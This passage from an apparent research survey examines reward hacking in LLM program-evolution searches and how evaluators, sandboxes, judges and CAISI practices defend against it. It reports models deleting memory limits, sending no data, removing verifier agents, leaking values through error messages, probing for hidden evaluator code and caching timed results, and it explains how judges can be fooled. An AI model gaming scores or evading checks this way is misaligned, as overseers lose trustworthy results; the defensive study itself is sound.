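In Prism, a task about placing language models on GPUs with limited memory, the model rewrote the file without the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, but the new program caught it and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses paths through the network. But it could rewrite the whole file, which let it leave out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

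When the model makes small edits, the evaluator's author can put code such as the memory limit outside the block that the model may change. This works only if the software rejects edits outside that block. OpenEvolve failed to reject them in the cache-compression searches described earlier. Small edits also keep each child program close to its parent, so a reviewer has less new code to check.

The size of the editable block also matters. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the search redesigned a team of language-model agents that write software. The score was 1 / (1 + f), where f is the number of teamwork failures that an automatic annotator found. When the search could change the agents' roles and communication, the share of programming tasks the team completed rose from 40% to 47%. Another search, which could add checking steps, reached 53%. A search that could also change which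 agents were on the team removed the agent that verified the work. Without a verification step, the annotator had no verification failures to count, but the team completed only 30% of the tasks.

Restricting edits makes the search less varied. A better program may need a different structure, and small edits can reach it only if the versions in between score well enough to survive. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve.

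Showing the model less code can also help when the search isn't exploiting the evaluator. On Cloudcast, a model that was shown the simulator's internal code wasted rounds on irrelevant details. Cheng and colleagues found it better to show only the function to be improved and a few helper functions.

### Running candidates in a separate process

Limits on editing protect the evaluator's source code, but a running program can still change whatever its process holds in memory. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), for example, the evaluator loads each candidate into the evaluator's own process and calls the candidate's main function. The score is the Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree and equals 1 when they are identical.

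Python runs the top-level code in a file when another program imports it. A candidate loaded this way could replace the function that calculates the Rand index with one that always returns 1, and the evaluator would then call the replacement. There is no sign that any candidate in the study did this.

A safer evaluator works in three steps:

1. It starts a new process and gives it the candidate's code and a copy of the inputs.
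2. The candidate writes its answer, such as a list of numbers, to a file.
3. The evaluator stops the process, reads the answer and calculates the score in its own process.

If the candidate and the evaluator run in separate processes, the candidate can't replace the scoring function, because the operating system gives each process its own memory. The candidate's output is safer in JSON, which holds only data, than in Python's pickle format, which can run code when the evaluator opens the file.

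Some frameworks use separate processes mainly to survive crashes and endless loops. LLM4AD's *Evaluate Module* has a wrapper that runs each evaluation in a separate process with a time limit. *CORAL* (2026) describes a similar setup with a default limit of 300 seconds. A separate process protects the score only if the scoring code runs outside the candidate's process. CORAL also keeps the scoring code in a private directory that the agents cannot read or change.

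Separate processes may still share files, and access to shared files was enough for the GenProg program to delete the correct answers. *AlgoEvo* (2026) therefore gives each run its own processes and working directory. Its software also compares the number of candidates the evaluator processed with the number the search generated. The researchers discard a run if these numbers differ or if a program has called the scoring function directly.

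### What a candidate can read

A candidate can't store the answers to test cases that neither it nor the language model can see. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, checked how well this protection worked. In their system, a language-model agent edits a program, runs experiments on it and submits it for scoring. The agents worked on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop. They knew how the researchers had generated the test cases but could not see them.

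The researchers compared this system with OpenEvolve and with a version in which the agents could not run experiments. At the time, a failed evaluation returned a traceback, Python's error report, which often includes file paths. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues reported an audit of all 90 runs and of 13 earlier attempts they had rerun after technical failures. They searched the code, feedback and recorded reasoning for signs of improper access, then reviewed every match by hand.

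Of the 131 failed evaluations in the 90 runs, 120 revealed the evaluator's location on the computer, and no candidate used it. But in two runs, agents deliberately used error messages to send back values their programs had calculated. One agent first tested whether it would see the text of an error, then submitted a program that tried about 150 packing rules on made-up data and reported their ranking in an error message. The other agent's program returned its internal counters.

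Neither agent obtained any hidden test data, and a failed evaluation earns no score, so these were not evaluation exploits. But both runs used the version in which agents were not supposed to run experiments, and the agents found a way to run some anyway. This slightly weakens the comparison that this version was meant to provide.

In three other attempts, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden cases from the scores, for instance by testing different seeds, the starting numbers that determine a random sequence. One agent claimed success, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched, close to the roughly 1.2% expected from guessing among the 81 possible sizes.

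In one run of a separate experiment on finding equations that fit a set of data, a traceback revealed where the evaluator was. Later candidates searched the task's directory, loaded the training data and returned their calculations in error messages. They recovered a frequency that the equation needed, and the result spread to the other two islands.

Peng and colleagues then made two changes and repeated the runs without experiments:

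- **Less feedback.** A failed evaluation now returns only the type of error and its place in the program, plus a message if the evaluator itself rejected the program. The archive keeps the printed output and the full traceback, but the agent can't see them.
- **A check before loading.** The evaluator rejects programs that import anything except NumPy and Python's math module, open files, run other code or use names with double underscores, which can give access to Python's internals.

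In the repeated runs, 14 of 3,988 submissions still tried to get values out of the evaluation, and none succeeded. Some information can always get through, however, because a program that can fail on any of 64 lines can send back one of 64 values through the line it fails on. Python programs can also define error types with custom names, so an evaluator should report only standard names.

These protections do not replace a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which Peng and colleagues did not have. In one run, the agent was told to stay in its directory, but an analysis script searched the computer for the evaluator's code and tried unsuccessfully to load it. They also tested LLM-SR, an older equation-finding system that ran candidates in forked processes, which start with a copy of the parent's memory. That copy included the test data, although no candidate tried to read it.

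Some searches can't hide the answers from the language model because it needs them to work out what went wrong. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve agent harnesses, lets the model read expected answers but write only to its harness and workspace. The scoring code and the count of rounds stay outside the sandbox. This protects the score from tampering, but the model could still copy answers into the harness. A fair final test therefore needs tasks whose answers the model has not seen.

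### What the evaluator accepts

An evaluator can turn unstated requirements into assertions, which are conditions that a result must meet before it gets a score. Suppose a candidate has to put 300 transactions in order, and its score is 300 divided by the time they take. A simple evaluator might look like this:

```
evaluate(candidate):
    load candidate into this process
    order = candidate.schedule(transactions)
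    time = simulate(order)
    return 300 / time
```

A full schedule that takes 150 seconds scores 2. A candidate that schedules three transactions in 3 seconds scores 100. The next version closes this gap and several others:

```
evaluate(candidate):
    result = run candidate in a new process
             with a copy of transactions,
             at most 60 seconds and 2 GB of memory
    if it crashed or exceeded a limit: return FAIL

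    order = result.output
    require: order is a list of whole numbers      (type)
    require: order has exactly 300 entries         (length)
    require: every entry is from 1 to 300          (range)
    require: no entry appears twice
    if any requirement is not met: return FAIL

    time = simulate(order, original transactions)
    if time < longest single transaction: return FAIL
    return 300 / time
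```

The length check alone would accept a program that listed the quickest transaction 300 times. Requiring 300 different whole numbers from 1 to 300 ensures that every transaction appears exactly once. FAIL has to rank below every valid score, or a crash could count as success, as it did in the early attack searches on Gemini.

Stating what a valid result must satisfy is also safer than listing reasons for rejection. A Python calculation can return NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. In circle packing, a test that rejects two circles if the distance between their centers is less than the sum of their radii would accept a radius of NaN, while a test that requires the distance to be at least that sum would reject it. Decimal results may also need a tolerance, unless the evaluator uses exact arithmetic.

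The best evidence for such checks comes from Oved and colleagues, who re-ran winning programs to see whether they had done the whole task. Transaction scheduling was one of the tasks with a faulty scorer. The table shows what each task's scorer would accept and how many runs ended with a best program of that kind. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

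| Task | Invalid result that the scorer accepted | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prism | Serving only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Reporting too low a price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | None found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the candidate's output themselves. Five tasks are too few to show that these checks caused the difference, and mathematical tasks may be easier to specify. Even so, requiring all 300 transactions cut AdaEvolve's advantage over writing independent programs from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

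The false prices in Cloudcast would pass checks on length, range and coverage. The simulator calculated the cost from network data the candidate returned, so a candidate could change the prices as well as the route. Rerunning the program gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the candidate's network with the original. The evaluator should take only decisions from a candidate, such as the route, and look up the prices in its own data.

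Strict rejection can discard useful work. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, so that the search can build on their good parts. To do this safely, an evaluator could give every invalid program a negative score that gets closer to zero as the program meets more requirements. A nearly valid program would then rank above one that meets few requirements but below every valid program.

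Time limits can also make scores less repeatable. Four of the 90 final programs in Peng and colleagues' first experiment tuned their own settings as they loaded, until a time limit, so a busy computer could lower their scores. The effect was small. On retesting, one score changed by less than 0.001 and the others did not change.

### Guidance from NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has searched the records of its own tests of AI agents for cheating and published advice on the problem. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide the cases into solution contamination, where a model finds the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. Most evaluation exploits in program evolution are grader gaming. According to NIST's *Background* page, a solution is cheating if it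 violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench coding tasks, models passed by disabling assertions in at least 0.2% of the records. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, models succeeded by crashing the target server instead of using the intended weakness in at least 4.8% of the records. Even the lower rate would matter in a search. If each candidate had an independent 0.2% chance of using an exploit, a search with 1,000 candidates would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one exploit.

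CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends four kinds of technical change:

- Stop agents from editing files that the scoring uses.
- Add checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as tests with different values.
- Remove files and records that reveal the answer.
- Fix bugs that allow unintended solutions.

In program evolution, a hidden check that affects every score can still leak information to the search over thousands of evaluations. Hiding the checking functions did not protect the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector. Some tests should therefore stay out of the search entirely.

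CAISI also advises evaluators to tell the model which rules they will enforce, and then to enforce them. Its own CVE-Bench instructions had banned looking up any extra information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target program's source code. They also did not say that the model had to use the specified weakness. The new rules allow the download and state that an attack that does not use that weakness counts as a failure.

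CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access but lets models install software and visit approved sites in cybersecurity tests. It says no single solution fits every test, because a model that can't use legitimate methods may appear less capable than it is.

### How the limits slow an honest search

Error messages help a language model repair programs that are nearly right. When Cheng and colleagues added automatic repairs to OpenEvolve, fixing a syntax error in one transaction scheduler raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. On a task about reordering database tables, a program that had timed out after 600 seconds was repaired to finish in 2.6 seconds and became the best of its run. Peng and colleagues' shorter error reports would still help with the syntax error, because they give its type and location.

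More detail does not always help. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on a task about running jobs cheaply on cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time:

| Feedback to the language model | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst cases | 13.0% |
| A detailed breakdown of every case | 10.2% |

The paper attributes the weaker result with full detail to overfitting. On this task, an evaluator could withhold most of the detail and still guide the search well, but withholding all of it harmed the results.

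Limits on what a program can import also rule out good solutions. OpenEvolve's best circle-packing program called an optimiser from the SciPy library, so Peng and colleagues' check would have rejected it before it loaded. An evaluator's author can approve extra libraries, but some of them can read files or start other programs.

The equation experiment shows how much slower a search can be when its only feedback is a score. One island that could not experiment on the training data began testing frequencies at its 54th submission and found a sufficiently accurate value at its 107th. Two of the three islands that could experiment on the data found the exact form of the equation by their first submission.

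An evaluator's author can recover some of this speed by giving agents a separate workspace with data they are allowed to use. In the bin-packing task, agents that could test programs on cases they made up produced programs that used 3.4% to 4.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the language model, compared with 5.5% to 6.3% for agents that could not experiment. The advantage held on cases the search had never used, but the language-model fees were about 2.5 to 11 times as high.

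## How are exploits caught while a search runs?

Limits set in advance don't prevent some exploits, so some systems also look for exploits during the search. They can have a second language model read each high-scoring candidate before it can become a parent. They can also periodically compare the evaluator's scores with more trustworthy ones, and repair the evaluator when the two sets of scores disagree.

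### A second agent that reads the code

Ishibashi and colleagues built an inspector of this kind into Vesper, their program-evolution system. After a candidate passes the evaluator, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A candidate flagged as an exploit cannot become a parent, however high its score.

The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem. They ran each setting twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. In some settings, the agents that wrote the candidates could also query a database of past attempts. The inspector always ran on the cheaper of the two models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

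| Model writing the candidates | Database of past attempts | Candidates flagged | Best score with inspector | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved the results of the stronger model, but these figures don't support that. With the inspector, the best score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other three. Two runs are too few to attribute the difference to the inspector, although it uses tokens. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no database, Vesper produced 338 candidates per run with the inspector and 452 without it.

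The inspector removed the absurd scores. Without it, the highest raw score from GPT-5.2-Codex was above ten billion, and the researchers had to discard every score above 3 to report a best result. A one-line cutoff could therefore remove the absurd scores too, because no valid packing on this task can score more than about 2.717. An inspector would be more useful against a plausible false score, such as 2.64, but the paper doesn't report how many exploits of that kind it caught or missed, or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

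The inspector probably missed at least one small gain. The winning program scored 2.63599, slightly above the strict record of 2.635983, so it seems to have benefited from the evaluator's tolerance.

The runs without an inspector still found excellent packings, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that one false score ruins a search. The researchers seem to have applied the cutoff only when they reported the results, so the false scores would have stayed in the archive during the search. Vesper keeps five islands and takes 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs, which may have helped. The exploits may also have appeared late in the runs.

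An inspector can also check code before the evaluator runs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to do machine-learning tasks. Some early versions shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it. The developers had another model, o3-mini, read the code first. Flagged code was not run and received a reward of −0.5. This saved computing time, but o3-mini had to judge the code without its score.

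### Judges, hidden tests and file checks compared

Better figures on accuracy come from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. It made cheating easy by letting each agent read and edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. The agents worked on each problem once, with no evolutionary search, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the methods stay accurate when thousands of candidates compete.

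The researchers compared three ways of detecting exploits in the work of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

The researchers kept up to ten test cases per problem hidden and suspected any program that passed all the visible cases but failed a hidden one. Of the fourteen programs that did this, seven were hacks, such as programs with stored answers, and three used rules of thumb that don't solve the problem in general. The other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

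A language-model judge read the problem and the final program to look for hacks. On the 290 submissions from Codex and Claude Code to problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On 18 submissions to problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. The older GPT-3.5 missed six of the twelve known hacks.

An automated check flagged any change to the test files. It caught only Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script in at least five runs and edited it in another. The submitted program was correct in all of these runs, and the deletions look like routine cleanup.

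Hidden tests added little to what the judges had found. Three of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed both the visible and hidden tests because both sets came from the same pool. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results could not reveal them.

That last weakness matters less in program evolution, because a hack that fails the visible tests gets a low score and rarely becomes a parent. Hidden tests should also be more useful there, since a long search has many more chances to overfit. But they can't expose a flaw they share with the visible tests.

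The results probably overstate how well the judges would work in other uses. Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect larger projects to be harder to judge. They also reviewed only 27 cases in full, nearly all of which some method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would usually have counted as honest.

The benchmark also suggests that a bad evaluator encourages exploits. Codex stored answers for four of the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, but for only one of the other 145. On some of the nine, it was almost impossible for a correct program to pass without storing answers.

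### The GSO detector

GSO is a benchmark of 102 tasks in which an agent has to speed up code in a real software project. A solution counts if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. In November 2025, two of its developers, Shetty and Jain (2025), added a detector for solutions that meet these conditions by cheating.

The detector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's changes, the agent's changes and a short set of rules for telling an improvement from a hack. GPT-5 classifies the solution several times independently, and the detector uses the majority verdict. If four of five verdicts are "hack", the detector labels the solution a hack with 80% confidence.

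It labelled 30% of all attempts as hacks on average. The correctness tests rejected many of these, but hacks that passed the tests still made up 18% of attempts. Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup reduced that to between 1% and 5%. For a search that ranks candidates by speed, the relevant figure is probably somewhere between 18% and that lower range, because a hack can beat the other programs in the archive without matching an expert.

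Reading the code can catch errors that tests miss. In one task, an agent had to select rows from a dataset, which is much faster if the row numbers are consecutive. Its code checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it would treat 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests missed the error because random row numbers almost never pass this check.

These rates are based on the detector's verdicts. Shetty and Jain tuned it by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but gives little information about the hacks it misses. The rates also describe models from 2025. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, leads Stanford AIMS Lab's table of GSO results with 44%.

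Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *PerfAgent*, which combined GSO's judge with a rule-based detector from SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark. The rule-based detector looks for code that inspects its caller in order to behave differently when timed. It missed the most common hack, which was to save the result of the first timed run and return it in all later runs. GSO's judge was better at catching this.

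Deng and colleagues ran the combined detector on an agent that had up to five attempts at each of 100 tasks and saw its running time after each attempt. The agent seemed to match the expert on 62 tasks, but the detector flagged 18 of those solutions, 14 of which saved results or other data between runs. The researchers then changed the script to time only the first run and repeated the experiment.

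| Timing method | Tasks on which the agent matched the expert | Flagged as hacks | Left after removing hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of many runs | 62 | 18 | 44 |
| First run only | 49 | 3 | 46 |

The last column hardly changed, which suggests that the detector had removed roughly the right number of solutions the first time. The better timer was still the more useful remedy because it didn't reward saved results, so the agent had less reason to use its attempts on them.

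### Repairing the evaluator during the search

Deng and colleagues repaired their timer by hand. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system in which the language model proposes the repairs itself. Unlike most program evolution, HASE trains the model during the search. The model is fairly small, with eight billion parameters.

HASE uses two evaluators. The local evaluator is cheap, scores every candidate and may contain mistakes, and the model can edit it. The trusted evaluator is out of the model's reach, and HASE consults it only occasionally. Each phase of the search works like this:

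1. The model writes candidates, and the local evaluator scores them.
2. At the end of the phase, the trusted evaluator scores a selection of them.
3. If the two scores for a candidate disagree, HASE adds the candidate to a list of mismatches.
4. HASE reviews the model's proposed patches to the local evaluator. It accepts a patch only if the patched evaluator gets more of the listed cases right, still works with the rest of the system and makes no new mistakes on a set of cases that must stay correct.

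The last condition rules out a patch that rejects everything, which would handle every false solution on the list correctly but also reject valid ones. The model also gains nothing by weakening the evaluator, because an edit to the evaluator earns a reward only when there is a mismatch, and the reward is proportional to the agreement the edit restores.

Luo and colleagues tested this on the 26-circle problem. They started with a local evaluator that checked the numbers and the radii but not whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square.

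| Stage | State of the local evaluator | Local score | Trusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two phases | No check for overlaps or the edges of the square | 35.459643 | 0 |
| After the first repair | Both checks, with an overlap tolerance of 10⁻⁸ | 2.607072 | 2.607072 |
| A later candidate | Unchanged | Above zero | 0 |
| End of the run | Overlap tolerance of 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

The first false score implies an average radius of 1.36 in a square with sides of length 1, so anyone who looked at it would have noticed the error. The second exploit was much harder to spot because a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can add only about 0.0000001 to the sum of the radii. HASE caught it because the trusted evaluator applied the stricter limit and scored it zero.

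The final score agrees with the strict record to six decimal places. It is slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, though Luo and colleagues say the two match. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² is too small for rounding to explain the difference.

In another run, on the Heilbronn problem with 11 points, the researchers deliberately left out the check that the points lay inside the triangle. The model soon placed points far outside it and got a false score of 0.027. After the repair, it reached a valid score of 0.036. A cutoff for implausibly high scores would have missed this exploit, since the false score was lower than the valid one.

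### Can a search learn to fool its judge?

A judge that reads every candidate becomes part of the evaluator, so the search favours candidates that get past it. If the judge recognises nine kinds of exploit out of ten, candidates that use the tenth survive and become parents. A candidate can also influence a language model that scores it, as AlphaEvolve did when it manipulated the models that played guards in a puzzle.

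Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that judges that were accurate beforehand became less accurate once models were trained against them. Vesper's model is frozen, so it can't learn this way, but selection could still have a milder version of the same effect. No published experiment seems to have measured a judge's accuracy at the start and end of a program-evolution run.

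A judge can miss an unfamiliar exploit even when nobody is trying to fool it. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested judges on agents that had to process a list of orders. An agent's score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. One exploit was to add unrequested orders. For example, an agent that had finished two of four required orders could raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two more.

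Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't flag them as manipulation in any of 25 new cases, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. On two exploits that the prompt did name, it caught nine of 14 attempts, while two fixed rules caught all 14. It therefore makes sense to use fixed rules for known exploits and a model judge for the rest, with modest expectations of the judge.

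A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result missed 65% of hacks and flagged 62.5% of honest runs, which is worse than random guessing. GSO's detector also receives the tests and an expert's solution. An inspector in program evolution should at least receive the evaluator's code, because it can't otherwise identify which flaws a program could exploit.

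### Honest code that gets flagged

METR's public challenge to write a fast GPU kernel for a kind of running total used Claude to check for reward hacking, and it produced a false alarm. According to the blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary setting that can hide delays in reading memory. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude called it legitimate in its written review. The system still flagged the kernel as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard.

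The contradiction suggests that the fault was in how the system turned the review into a verdict, although the post doesn't establish the cause. The setting hadn't made the kernel faster. It processed about 423,000 elements per second, compared with about 430,000 for the participant's earlier version.

GPT-5 raised one false alarm on EvilGenie's sound problems, classing a legitimate program as a rule of thumb because the code contained an adjustable parameter. This error is more worrying for program evolution, where changes to numerical settings are the most common kind of edit. A judge that repeatedly made this error could reject a large share of legitimate candidates.

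False alarms can outnumber real exploits even if the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, ten of which are exploits. If the judge catches nine of the ten but also flags 2% of the honest programs, it raises about 20 false alarms. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a detector whose developers seem to have expected something similar. Simple pattern rules first pick out suspicious commands and files, and the judge's prompt then includes a warning that most of the candidates it sees will be false positives.

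Wrongly rejecting a random legitimate program usually does little harm, because the search produces many similar ones, while a single missed exploit can take over the archive. The harm is greater when the judge consistently rejects one kind of program, because the search then can't explore that approach. It would be safer to set flagged programs aside instead of deleting them, and to have a person review any that would have become the new best.

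### What a repair depends on

A patch to the evaluator covers only the exploits that have already appeared. HASE's first repair left the tolerance too loose, and nobody noticed until a later candidate exploited it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator that agrees with the listed cases may still be wrong about future ones. Their rule for accepting patches might even allow one that memorised the listed false solutions and rejected only those.

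The trusted evaluator limits the damage because it keeps sampling candidates after each repair. But it runs only at the end of a phase, and an exploit can fill a small archive within a few dozen rewrites. More frequent checks would catch exploits sooner but use more compute. A repair that removes the cause, as timing only the first run did, also lasts longer than one that bans the particular code someone found.

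More fundamentally, HASE needs an evaluator that is always right. For circle packing, such an evaluator takes a few lines of code and runs in a fraction of a second, so the researchers could have used it on every candidate and had nothing to repair. Their experiments show that the method can work, but on problems that don't need it. When they applied HASE to predicting share prices, they kept the evaluator fixed because they consider such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

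Where no perfect evaluator exists, a slower and stricter one can take its place, such as the robustness check that CompoundingKernel runs on each new best kernel. The stricter evaluator has to fail in different ways from the local one, because an exploit that both accept won't appear in the list of mismatches. When Sakana tested its best kernels on extra inputs, that test may have accepted the same exploit as the local evaluator.
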